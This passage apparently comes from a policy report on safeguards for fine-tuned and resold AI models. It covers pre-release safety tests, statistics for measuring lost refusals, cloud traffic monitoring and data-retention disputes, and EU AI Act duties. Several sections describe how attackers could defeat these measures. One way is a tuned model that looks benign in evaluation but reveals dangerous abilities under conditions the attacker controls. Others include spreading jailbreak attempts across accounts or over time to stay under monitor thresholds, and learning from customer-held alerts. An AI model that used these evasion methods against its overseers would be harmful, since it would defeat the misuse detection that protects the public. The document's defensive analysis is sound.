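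The same result is less discouraging for a service that keeps the weights, because the service decides how much training a customer may buy and a defence only has to last up to that limit. P can measure the model's harmfulness and ability at several points up to the limit, run the same attack on an undefended model for comparison, and refuse longer training jobs.

### What the services check before release

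OpenAI tests every tuned model in 13 categories before the customer can use it, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*. One category, "illicit", covers advice on how to commit illegal acts, so it should cover some of the requests a dishonest user would make to a legal assistant. Others cover harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and sensitive data. Each category has a fixed pass mark, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers fail. It tells the customer which categories the model failed and also advises customers to run their own tests.

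Microsoft tests the tuned model by simulating a conversation with it. The published description uses the same four categories as the data screen. It names older models, so Microsoft may test GPT-5 differently, but its more recent data policy still describes a safety evaluation of tuned models. If the model fails, Microsoft tells the customer which categories it failed and does not charge for the training. If a customer pauses a job, Microsoft also evaluates the intermediate copy before the customer can use it.

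The four categories in Microsoft's published test omit fraud and economic harm, where fine-tuning is especially likely to weaken refusals. This leaves a serious gap for B, because a tuned assistant could pass the test and still help D's trainee defraud a client.

Google Cloud puts more of the work on the customer. Its overview of Gemini tuning describes no safety test of the tuned copy, though Google may well run checks that it does not describe there. After successful reinforcement fine-tuning, the service deploys the tuned model to the customer's project, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. Google Cloud tells developers that they need to understand and test its generative models in general, and it supplies filters and safety scores to help. B should assume that nobody has tested its copy unless Google confirms otherwise.

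On Amazon Bedrock, AWS would have to run any such test, because P has no access to the copy there. B should get a written answer from AWS on whether it tests tuned copies, which categories the tests cover, and whether a failure blocks release.

A fixed pass mark has an advantage over B's own judgement because B wants to launch. But the service can change its test without warning. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a dataset that had once produced a passing model later produced a failing one, with the same settings and random seed. A forum reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. If B has promised D a new version by a certain date, it needs to allow time for a failure it did not cause.

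### Comparing the tuned model with the original

A pass mark shows whether the tuned copy is acceptable to the service, but not how much B changed it. To measure the change, B has to send the same harmful requests to P's original and to the tuned copy, with the same system prompt and other settings. B should do this once without the classifiers, if the service allows it, to measure the damage to the model's own refusals, and once with them, to measure what harmful output a user could still get.

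Suppose B sends 500 requests to each model. The original gives 10 harmful answers (2%) and the tuned copy gives 30 (6%). The increase is 4 percentage points, but another 500 requests of the same kind would give a slightly different figure. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates and n for the number of requests, the usual 95% interval is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The square root is 0.0123, and 1.96 times that is 0.024, so the interval runs from about 1.6 to 6.4 points. Tuning has almost certainly made this copy worse, but the increase could be small or as much as three times the original rate.

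| Requests to each model | Harmful answers, before → after | Increase, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 → 3 | 4 points (about −4 to 12) |
| 500 | 10 → 30 | 4 points (1.6 to 6.4) |
| 5,000 | 100 → 300 | 4 points (3.2 to 4.8) |

With 50 requests the interval includes zero, although the measured rates are identical. The formula is also rough with so few harmful answers. A contract that requires "no statistically significant increase" in harmful answers would therefore reward B for running a small test. It is better to agree in advance on the largest tolerable increase and require the top of the interval to fall below it. If B and D had agreed on 3 points, both the copy in the example and the one tested with 50 requests would fail.

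Detecting a small increase takes many requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, B would need to send about 3,800 requests to each model. Software can send them in about an hour, but someone has to check the scoring.

B can learn a little more from the same requests by recording the result for each one. If the 10 requests that defeated the original also defeated the tuned copy, then the responses to 20 requests changed from safe to harmful and none changed from harmful to safe. A formula for paired results narrows the interval to about 2.3 to 5.7 points. B can also use the list of those 20 requests to see where tuning weakened the model's resistance, which it can't tell from the two totals.

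A model that gives no harmful answers to 300 independent test requests could still answer about 1% of such requests harmfully. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful answers is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. Dividing 500 requests equally among OpenAI's 13 categories would leave about 38 for each, and no failures in 38 is compatible with a rate of more than 7%. B should therefore use most of its requests to test fraud, money laundering and other topics that someone might plausibly ask a legal assistant about, and rely on the service's test for the rest.

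These intervals account only for error from the choice of requests. Results can also vary because a model that picks its words partly at random may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Fraser and colleagues studied this variation in 150 saved copies of tuned models because they needed to know whether a safety score would repeat before they could compare defences. If a request gets a harmful answer one time in ten, trying it ten times instead of once raises the chance of seeing a harmful answer from 10% to 65%.

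Tuning again also produces a different copy, and changing only the random seed can move the score by more than the whole increase in the example. B therefore has to test the copy it will sell. If B keeps tuning until a copy passes, the passing score will overstate how well that copy resists jailbreaks, because chance in the test itself affects which copy passes. If each bad copy has a one-in-five chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five bad copies passes is 67%. B should retest the passing copy with requests it has not used before, and must keep the test requests out of the safety examples.

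The scoring can also be wrong. Microsoft has a tool that compares an original and a tuned model side by side, and its safety evaluations use one GPT-4o model to generate attacks and another to label the answers. Microsoft warns that the labels may contain errors, that the evaluations work best in English, and that they do not replace manual attacks designed for a particular product. The Lyon law firm should not accept English scores for an assistant that its lawyers use in French. Microsoft also says it has not evaluated Anthropic's models or the open models it hosts from Hugging Face, so B cannot assume that the original versions of those models were safe either.

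A lawyer should read every answer that the software labels harmful and a random sample of the others. In the example, that means 40 flagged answers and perhaps 100 others, which would take about a day if half of them need some thought. B should also ask both models a few hundred legitimate questions about crime, because an assistant that refuses too many of these could still meet the safety target.

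### Why the test says little about a determined attacker

The comparison estimates how often the model fails on a fixed list of requests, but an attacker uses other requests and needs only one success. B's perfect score in 300 tries does not rule out a true failure rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would still pass all 300 tries 5% of the time. An attacker who makes 300 independent tries against such a model has a 95% chance of at least one success.

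A real attacker would succeed even more often by learning from each refusal. Testing more ordinary requests would narrow the interval around B's estimate, but the estimate would still understate that attacker's success rate. To measure that rate, B or P's service has to hire skilled testers to run the kind of timed attack that P could run for the AI Office. Two testers for a week might cost B more than the tuning did, so P's service could reasonably arrange these tests for its riskiest customers and leave B to run only the comparison.

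Even skilled testers may fail to detect a dangerous model if the customer is the attacker. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* warns that a tuned model may seem completely benign in evaluation and reveal dangerous abilities only under conditions that the attacker knows. A service that relied on a test before release would then approve the kind of model it most needed to block. The best defence is probably to keep checking what the model does after release, and to vet customers so that it is hard to open a new account after losing one.

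### Release, classifiers and withdrawal

The service should be able to block a release because it has seen many tuned copies and can tell whether B's scores are unusual, which B cannot. B should also be able to refuse a release that the service would allow because, unlike the service, B knows that D's lawyers will ask about fraud every day. But B should not be able to override a block, since a malicious customer could then release a model that failed the service's test.

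After release, B's damaged copy relies more on the service's classifiers than the original did, so a filter setting that was reasonable for P's model may be too loose for B's. If B asks to turn a filter down, the service should recheck the test scores before agreeing. Classifiers may also block an accurate summary of an assault, which brings back the problem with criminal judgments.

The service can respond to suspected misuse in stages, as OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes. OpenAI may first hold back an answer while it runs more checks, and may later block an individual user's access to the model if the customer has attached an identifier for that user. This would let the service stop D's trainee without cutting off everyone else at D.

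If the fault lies in the tuned copy and not in one user, somebody has to withdraw the copy. The least disruptive way is to send all requests to P's original model until B has a repaired version. The assistant's legal answers would get worse for a few weeks, but it would keep working, and its refusals would be those that P tested. To prepare for this, B has to check that its product works with the original model and make sure that model is still available. OpenAI will stop offering GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

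### The record that P and B should keep

If the assistant later helps someone commit fraud, each company will want to show what it checked. P and B hold different evidence, so a single shared file would either be incomplete or give P access to documents belonging to B's clients. The table assumes that P runs the service. If C runs it, C should keep the records listed in P's column and send P a summary of the scores, without the documents.

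| Check | P keeps | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and purpose | Who approved B, on what evidence, for what use | What it told P about the product and its users |
| Training data | Version of the screen, thresholds, number of examples flagged in each category, and a digital fingerprint of the file | The file itself, its sources, what B removed and why |
| Training | Exact original model, method, settings, random seed, safety examples added, total training so far | Every run it ordered, including the failures |
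| Tests | Scores by category for the original and the tuned copy, with the pass marks in force that day | Requests, both models' answers, labels, corrections by human readers, and unnecessary refusals |
| Decision | Who or what allowed the release, and any exception | The largest increase it had agreed to tolerate, and who approved the launch |
| After release | Filter settings and every change to them; suspensions and withdrawals | Complaints, blocked users, repairs and repeat tests |

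A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. P can use it to confirm years later that B has handed over the same training data, without having kept a copy of any client's letter. Few people at B need to read the record of harmful answers, and it needs its own protection because it contains the help that the safeguards are supposed to withhold.

Services do not keep all of this today. Microsoft logs only whether a tuned model was deployable, so an Azure customer would have to save the message that names any failed categories, and would have to run its own comparison to get any scores. P should keep the scores even when they are embarrassing. After an incident, it helps P to have a record that the copy passed by a wide margin. P could also learn from narrow passes across hundreds of customers' copies that its original model loses its refusals too easily.

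## Monitoring misuse when a model is sold through a cloud platform

People can misuse a model that has passed every test, and some of that misuse is visible only to a company that can look at many requests together. When a cloud platform resells a provider's model, the provider often cannot do this, so another company has to.

### Misuse that no single request reveals

An attacker may send the same harmful request hundreds of times with small changes, hoping one version gets through. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this attack as one reason to store traffic, along with espionage and extortion campaigns that are visible only across many requests. Some misuse may never set off a filter. In a briefing reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described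 a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A network administrator might have good reasons to ask both questions, but a company that sees them together can look more closely.

Suppose B's users send a million requests through C in a month. The trainee at D sends 400 of them while trying to break the legal assistant. C's classifier flags 10% of the trainee's requests and mistakenly flags 0.1% of everyone else's, so C has 40 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. A reviewer would find misuse in about one of every 26 flags. The extra 40 flags would also be hard to notice in the monthly total, because the number of false flags typically varies by about 32 (the square root of 1,000) by chance.

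Grouping the flags by user works much better, but C can do it only if B supplies user identifiers. If B has 2,000 users who send about 500 requests each, an honest user gets half a flag a month on average. If the classifier's mistakes were independent, the chance of an honest user getting ten or more flags in a month would be about one in six billion, and the trainee has 40. In practice the mistakes are not independent, since a criminal lawyer may set off the classifier every day, so somebody still has to read a few conversations before suspending anyone.

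A more careful attacker would spread the 400 requests over 40 accounts and get about one flag on each. Nearly 800 of B's honest users would have at least one flag too. To find this attacker, C would have to compare the requests themselves and notice that 40 accounts are sending variations of the same text.

Counting flags does not require keeping prompts, which matters for the argument about privacy. Under zero data retention, a model provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed them. According to Anthropic's *What products does it apply to?*, the company still keeps its classifiers' results for customers with this arrangement. The reasons to keep prompts as well are therefore to find misuse that no classifier flagged at the time, to detect attacks spread over several accounts, and to check whether a flag was right.

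Selling a model through resellers makes it harder to piece together evidence of misuse. An attacker with accounts on three cloud platforms leaves about a third of the evidence on each. The model provider has the best reason to compare all three, but it may not see any of the evidence.

### Who watches the traffic

Companies have found three ways to arrange the monitoring.

| Arrangement | Who can see the traffic | Who acts on a flag | If that company does nothing |
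|---|---|---|---|
| C hosts the model and reviews traffic (Amazon Bedrock) | C | C questions or suspends B | P sees no content and may never find out |
| P hosts the model behind C's storefront (Claude in Microsoft Foundry) | P | P can refuse requests; C can close the account | C sees log-ins and bills, but not what B's users asked |
| B holds the data, and P's or C's software checks it | B, and the software | B; in OpenAI's version, OpenAI too | With OpenAI's version, OpenAI can still cut B off; with Anthropic's, misuse may continue unless another safeguard stops it |

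In all three cases, classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, so the model keeps some protection even if a company ignores its flags.

How much traffic AWS keeps on Bedrock depends on the model. For Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS stores all traffic for up to 30 days, scans it with software, and may have its staff read what a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models, it stores only the flagged traffic. This exposes far less of a customer's work, but if no classifier flagged either of the two questions in Houze's example, AWS would have stored neither and could not connect them.

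AWS's documentation on abuse detection does not mention telling a model's provider when AWS suspends a customer. A suspended customer could open an account on another platform, and a provider such as Anthropic would have no reason to watch for that customer unless its contract with AWS covers such notice.

The arrangement is reversed for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI products. In *Clarification Need*, posted on Microsoft's forum in April, Meyer (2026) asked what data Anthropic keeps when customers use Claude this way. A Microsoft moderator replied that Anthropic processes the prompts and answers on its own infrastructure, while Microsoft handles identity, billing and the programming interface. The moderator could not point to any document specifying how long Anthropic kept the data, and advised against assuming that it kept none.

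This lets P see the traffic again but splits the evidence in another way. If somebody steals B's credentials, Anthropic may notice unusual requests and Microsoft may notice a log-in from an unusual place. Either sign could look innocent alone, so the two companies need an agreed way to compare them quickly.

AWS sells Claude under both of these arrangements. On Bedrock, AWS runs the model and keeps the traffic. On Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product, Anthropic handles retained data under the same controls as for its direct customers. If B tells D only that it "uses Claude through AWS", D cannot know which company's staff might read its lawyers' questions.

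### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

The third arrangement came out of a dispute that began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic classed both as "Covered Models", its term for models whose greater capabilities make misuse more dangerous, and required that their prompts and answers be kept for 30 days on every platform.

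On Bedrock, the change involved data sharing as well as retention. AWS told customers in its launch post that they had to agree to share their data with Anthropic before they could use Fable 5, and that the data would then leave AWS's security boundary. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* explains that this mattered because the data had stayed inside AWS with every earlier model on Bedrock, a guarantee that had got Bedrock through many companies' procurement and legal reviews.

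Customers objected quickly. One German user wrote that the rule would be a deal-breaker, and a healthcare customer asked whether it would now need a separate agreement with Anthropic. Chris Farris of Securosis, a security research firm, argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between customers and model providers. He also criticised the launch, because a single command could switch on sharing for an entire account and customers' security teams had no warning. AWS had a control that blocked the setting across an organisation, but published it only after the launch and without an announcement.

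The companies also differed on where the data went. Farris pointed out that Anthropic said on its support page that retained Bedrock data stayed in AWS, while AWS said it left. Both statements could have been true if Anthropic's staff and software read the data where AWS stored it, but a customer could not rely on that guess in a compliance file.

On 12 June, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models from all users to comply with a US export-control directive. The models had been available for three days. The withdrawal was unrelated to the 30-day retention rule, which still applied when Fable 5 later returned to general sale.

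Anthropic defended the rule in a risk report in August. The company expected customers to dislike the rule and saw "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. But it considered the rule essential for catching attacks that span many requests. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that even Microsoft had restricted its internal use of the models. On 19 August OpenAI announced that it was testing a way to monitor its most advanced models without retaining customers' data.

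Anthropic responded on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer stores the traffic in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, and automated software checks it. Anthropic had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the system was ready.

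AWS also took over the human review of ordinary Bedrock traffic, as it announced in its post introducing Fable 5.1. AWS now calls the June sharing setting "legacy" and says that an account with the setting still active shares nothing with model providers, so customers who agreed to sharing in June do not have to change anything.

### The position in December 2026

Anthropic did not drop its data retention requirement, so the headline on Willing's article overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets a default minimum of 30 days on every platform for the models it lists, which now include Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The rules on who can hold the data and who can read it have changed.

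Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reached public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, adds that on Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves that company's environment. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" without prompts or responses for the customer's security team.

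| Where B buys a Covered Model | Who keeps the traffic by default | With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic, or through Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | B keeps it; automated systems check it |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | B keeps it; AWS runs the checks |
| Google Cloud | Google Cloud, according to Anthropic | B keeps it; Google runs the checks |
| Microsoft Foundry | Apparently Anthropic, which runs the model | Not yet available |

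The default on Google Cloud is less certain than the table indicates. In its terms for Fable 5, Google asks customers to agree to share data with Anthropic for misuse monitoring, while Anthropic says that retained data stays in Google's cloud. Farris found the same ambiguity on Bedrock in June. A customer should ask Google and Anthropic to resolve this for Google Cloud in writing.

Bedrock customers with temporary zero retention have it only until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep all their Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days. Customers who want to avoid this have less than four weeks to move to their own storage.

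B may not qualify for the temporary arrangement, because Anthropic limits it to customers' "own internal business applications" and B sells its assistant to law firms. Some companies that build products on Claude can extend zero retention to their own eligible customers, but only on terms agreed with Anthropic. If B has promised D that nobody keeps the questions D's lawyers ask, B needs such an agreement before it builds on a Covered Model.

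Customers can also run Claude where its provider sees less of how they use it. On 2 December, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers could run Claude inside their own data centres on AWS systems. That should ease worries about where data goes, but D or B would need to settle in the contract who monitors the traffic there and who can switch the model off.

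### How OpenAI's version differs

OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, resembles Anthropic's in that the customer can store the content while software looks for patterns across requests. The main difference is that OpenAI also gets an alert. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the alert gives only the type of activity and its severity, which OpenAI can use to decide whether to act against the customer. OpenAI's staff do not see the content, even when the software flags it. The customer can investigate using its own records and may share them with OpenAI to appeal.

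Anthropic emphasises in its announcement that flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff handle them, but does not make clear whether it also receives a limited alert. Anthropic still applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to customers with temporary zero retention, and it can withdraw that arrangement in response to misuse.

OpenAI can also make exceptions to zero retention by excluding particular models for a particular customer. It can then store the content in encrypted form on its own systems, without human review unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can also let its staff read what its classifiers flag. It has to notify the customer in writing first. Advance notice is fair to an honest customer, but it also gives a malicious one time to stop.

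Zero retention does not cover OpenAI's fine-tuning jobs. If a builder fine-tunes a model on confidential letters through OpenAI, data from that job stays with OpenAI until the builder deletes it, even if OpenAI keeps none of the questions users later ask.

### Weighing safety against confidentiality

The safety case for keeping traffic is strong in principle. A system cannot detect a pattern over time without retaining some data, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Pogorelec cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations, documented by Anthropic in September, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Software that deleted each request immediately would probably have missed the connection. Anthropic also introduced a rule that it expected to lose it business,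 which counts in its favour.

The case for 30 days in particular is weaker. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a "meaningful" period without showing why this should be 30 days. Anthropic also hasn't disclosed how far back the software looks under the new system, which affects how much an attacker can hide by spreading out requests. In the earlier example, a trainee who sent one request a day for 400 days would have about three flags in any 30-day period, and around 29 of B's 2,000 honest users would have at least as many. A longer window would catch more of the attackers who work slowly, but it would also reduce users' privacy.

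Review by staff at AWS or Anthropic has a substantial drawback for a law firm, because D's lawyers may put privileged facts about a client's defence into the assistant and outsiders would be reading them. Anthropic acknowledges that many customers work under rules about who may see such material and already have trained staff who are allowed to see it.

Data protection law adds more work. If Anthropic can read the traffic, it becomes another company processing personal data on D's behalf. B and D then have to revise their contracts and records, and D has to agree to the addition. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows a company to store personal data for a defined purpose and period if it can justify doing so. Willing therefore overstates the law in reporting that storing proprietary data violates it.

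Moving the review from Anthropic to AWS does little to protect data from the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies control, even when they store it abroad. Farris worried that the Act would reach data held by Anthropic, but AWS, Microsoft and Google are American companies too. A European firm is safer if nobody keeps a copy, or if it holds the copy itself under keys that the cloud company cannot use. The second option still leaves some risk, because the monitoring software has to be able to read the content in some form.

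On balance, customer-held storage resolves most of the confidentiality objections and still lets software find patterns. Its main weakness is that detection helps only if somebody acts on what the software finds.

### Whether customers will report themselves

A customer whose credentials have been stolen has every reason to act, so sending the flag to that customer is probably the fastest way to stop the misuse, provided that someone there reads it. Help Net Security points out that customers now have to staff the alert queue. A large bank has people on duty at night, but B may have one engineer who checks alerts once a week.

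A customer with a dishonest employee has reason to stop the misuse but also to keep it quiet. If a flag leads D to the trainee, D will probably close the trainee's account. But it may well not report the incident to B or P, because that could embarrass the firm or reveal something about a client. P then never learns which wording got past its safeguards, and the same wording still works for other customers' trainees.

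If the customer itself is the attacker, self-review helps it evade detection. The attacker can learn from the flags which activity the software detected, and change tactics until the flags stop. Both companies approve customers before offering them these arrangements, which reduces the risk. But they approve an organisation as a whole, and the person who reads its alerts may be the one misusing the model.

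OpenAI's version handles this better because the customer cannot suppress the alert. It also gives the customer a reason to be open, since a company cut off by OpenAI will want to show that its activity was legitimate. But OpenAI has to act on an alert whose contents it cannot check, so it could suspend a hospital over a false alarm or hesitate to suspend a real attacker. Gogia also sees verification as the hard part, and thinks that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it.

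A contract could close much of the gap without exposing anyone's documents. For the most serious flags, P would receive the category, the severity and a case number at the same time as the customer. The customer would have a fixed period, perhaps two working days, to report what it found, and would be suspended if it did not reply. If the cause was a jailbreak, the customer would also send P the wording with the client's details removed. AWS already treats a failure to respond as grounds for suspension, so this would mostly extend an existing practice.

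### Stolen credentials on Azure

The Storm-2139 case involved a failure that the model provider was badly placed to catch. Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network of people who used stolen customer credentials to reach AI services, including the Azure service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. They sold access to others, who used it to make harmful material such as non-consensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft discovered the activity in July 2024 and sued in December. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

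The requests reached Azure under the names of real, paying customers. Checking those customers would have found no wrongdoing, though some had left their credentials where others could find them. OpenAI had trained the models but could not see the prompts. Better safety training might have made the models refuse more of the requests, but it could not have revealed that the credentials were stolen.

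Both the customers and Microsoft could have noticed the misuse. The customers could see their own bills and usage records, and could have replaced their credentials. Microsoft could see the requests, where they came from, and the same tools appearing in several customers' accounts. No single customer could have seen that overlap, which is a good reason for the platform to keep looking for patterns across accounts even when each customer reviews its own flags.

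Records are useful for more than detection. In this case, Microsoft had to trace the people behind the network and persuade a court to act against them, which would have been much harder without stored evidence. In customer-held systems, a thief with wide enough access to B's cloud account might be able to read or delete the alerts stored there, so B should also have them sent to a separate system.

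### The reseller's place in the AI Act

A cloud platform is often best placed to detect misuse of the models it resells, but the AI Act gives it no clear duty to monitor for it, because reselling another company's model does not make the platform that model's provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are providers of their own models, but this does not make them responsible as providers for the models they resell.

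The Act has categories for companies in the middle of a supply chain. An importer brings a foreign company's product onto the EU market, and a distributor makes a product available there. C looks like a distributor, but the Act defines both roles in terms of AI systems, not general-purpose models, so on a literal reading a company that resells only access to a model is neither an importer nor a distributor. The main duties of both roles also concern high-risk systems.

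That reading depends on what C sells. Under Recital 97, a model becomes a system when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. If C offers P's model with a chat window, filters and a tool for searching documents, it may be supplying an AI system. If it does so under its own name, it may also be that system's provider. The Act does not specify how much C must add. Even then, C would owe a robustness duty only if the system were high-risk, which a general chat window usually is not.

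C could also take on a limited duty through B. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. If B built a high-risk product on C's platform, such as a tool for screening job applicants, B could use this rule to ask C for records of flagged traffic. B's legal assistant for a private law firm would probably not count as high-risk.

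The same gap affects what C is entitled to know. P must give information to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. If C only resells access, it has no clear right to that information, even though it may decide which filters run.

For now, the Act affects C mostly through P's duties. P must still reduce systemic risk, and keep any promise under the Code of Practice to monitor its model, even if it sells through a channel where it cannot see how the model is used. If C reviews the traffic, P should therefore require C by contract to keep the monitoring running and to report serious misuse, successful attacks and the number of flags it investigated. The Commission can fine P if these arrangements prove inadequate, but the model rules give it no equivalent power to fine C for ignoring a flag.

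OpenAI and AWS treat child sexual abuse material differently, because US law requires companies to report it when they find it. Neither company lets the customer decide how to handle it. OpenAI keeps suspected images for manual review even for customers with zero retention, and AWS may store and review them and report them to the authorities.

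## What application builders and deployers must do

The AI Act sets duties for B, which builds the legal assistant, and for D, the law firm that uses it, but almost all the duties relevant to jailbreaks apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it plays a safety role in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or helping judges decide cases.

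### Robustness and oversight of high-risk systems

Article 15 applies to the provider of a high-risk system, which would be B. The system must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It must also withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance, including, where appropriate, through inputs designed to make the model produce errors.

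That wording fits a litigant who hides an instruction to the model in a court filing. It fits D's trainee less well, because the trainee has an account and is not obviously an unauthorised third party. But B would be unwise to rely on this gap, because Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a provider can easily foresee that some users will try to jailbreak a chatbot.

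What counts as an appropriate level is still unsettled because the technical standards that should help define it are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with an Annex III use, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 15 or Article 26.

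A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. One lawful sale before the start date is enough, so if B sells a court assistant to a single court in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to other courts without meeting Article 15. Systems for public authorities, which probably include courts, must still comply by 2 August 2030. B will probably lose the exemption sooner, because P is likely to retire the underlying model before then, and moving the assistant to a new model looks like a significant change.

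Under the regulation, B can also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, but only for requirements that B's formal declaration under that law covers. A declaration that did not cover jailbreaks would not help.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, D, and does not require it to make the model resist jailbreaks. D would have to follow B's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If D had reason to think the system was dangerous even when used as instructed, it would have to tell B and the authorities and stop using it. D would also have to report serious incidents to B immediately. These reports would cover some of the failures that B needs to know about.

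### Taking over the provider's duties

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A company that only adds its name can agree with the original provider to divide the duties differently.

A change is a substantial modification, regardless of how much compute it uses, if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects compliance with requirements such as Article 15, or alters the system's purpose. Suppose a court buys a high-risk assistant from B and fine-tunes it on its own judgments. If B had not planned for this and the tuning weakens the assistant's resistance to attack, the court probably becomes the provider, even if the run is small. The same small run would not count under the one-third rule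 for general-purpose models.

D could also become a provider without modifying the model. If it starts using the legal assistant to rank applicants for trainee posts, it has probably changed the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one. D would then owe the Article 15 duty for a model it cannot inspect. It is less clear whether the rule applies if one partner pastes in a few CVs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leaves such questions to separate guidelines on Article 25, which the Commission is still preparing.

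The July regulation makes it easier for a new provider to get help. B would have to give D technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing where relevant. But B would not have to do any of this if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. B has good reason to include that restriction in its terms, so D should check for it before putting the product to a new use.

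A builder of a high-risk system also has a stronger claim on its suppliers. The written agreements required by Article 25(4) now expressly cover suppliers of AI models, and authorities will be able to fine companies that don't comply. The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models, so if P publishes its weights and B builds a court assistant on them, P would need an agreement with a company it may never have heard of. Standard licence terms might be enough, but this is unclear from the text.

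### Whether the legal assistant is high-risk

B's assistant for law firms is probably not high-risk. The closest entry in Annex III is point 8(a), which covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to facts, and systems used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. The European Commission says in its draft guidelines that tools for parties and their lawyers fall outside this entry, because lawyers do not act on a court's behalf. That holds even when D uses the assistant to prepare documents for a court.

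A version that helps judges apply the law is probably high-risk, even if it never recommends a decision and a judge checks every answer. The classification depends on whether the assistant interprets material or only finds it.

| Version of B's assistant | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts letters and court documents for D's lawyers | No | Lawyers act for a party, not for the court |
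| Searches case law for judges by keyword or area of law | No | It only retrieves sources |
| Builds a timeline for judges from documents in evidence | No | It organises the facts without evaluating them |
| Reads the facts of a case and suggests precedents to a judge | Yes | It helps to interpret and apply the law |
| Drafts decisions in small claims | Yes | It is close to the decision and affects it |
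| Helps a partner at D who is sitting as an arbitrator to decide a dispute | Yes | Annex III covers similar uses in dispute resolution |

The last row shows how a product for law firms could become high-risk even if no judge uses it. A lawyer whom a court appoints as an expert may also count as acting on the court's behalf.

B's advertising can also affect whether its product is high-risk. If B presents the assistant as suitable for a broad range of uses and does not consistently exclude the high-risk ones, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material contradicts it. For example, B could make its product high-risk by advertising it "for every legal professional" beside a photograph of a judge. To avoid this, B should rule out judging, arbitration and recruitment in its instructions, contracts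 and advertising.

These conclusions rest on a draft that does not bind the courts. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The exclusion of lawyers' tools seems unlikely to change, since the Act itself refers to use by a judicial authority or on its behalf. The distinction between searching and interpreting is more likely to change, because a language model that summarises what it finds does some of both.

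The assistant for judges and the assistant for law firms could run on the same tuned model and be vulnerable to the same jailbreak, yet Article 15 would cover only the assistant for judges. The Act classes a system as high-risk based on how its intended use may affect people's safety and rights, so the classification is a poor guide to which products criminals will want to misuse. Gardhouse and colleagues find that malicious misuse gets relatively little attention in the Act.

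### A safeguards rule for every AI system

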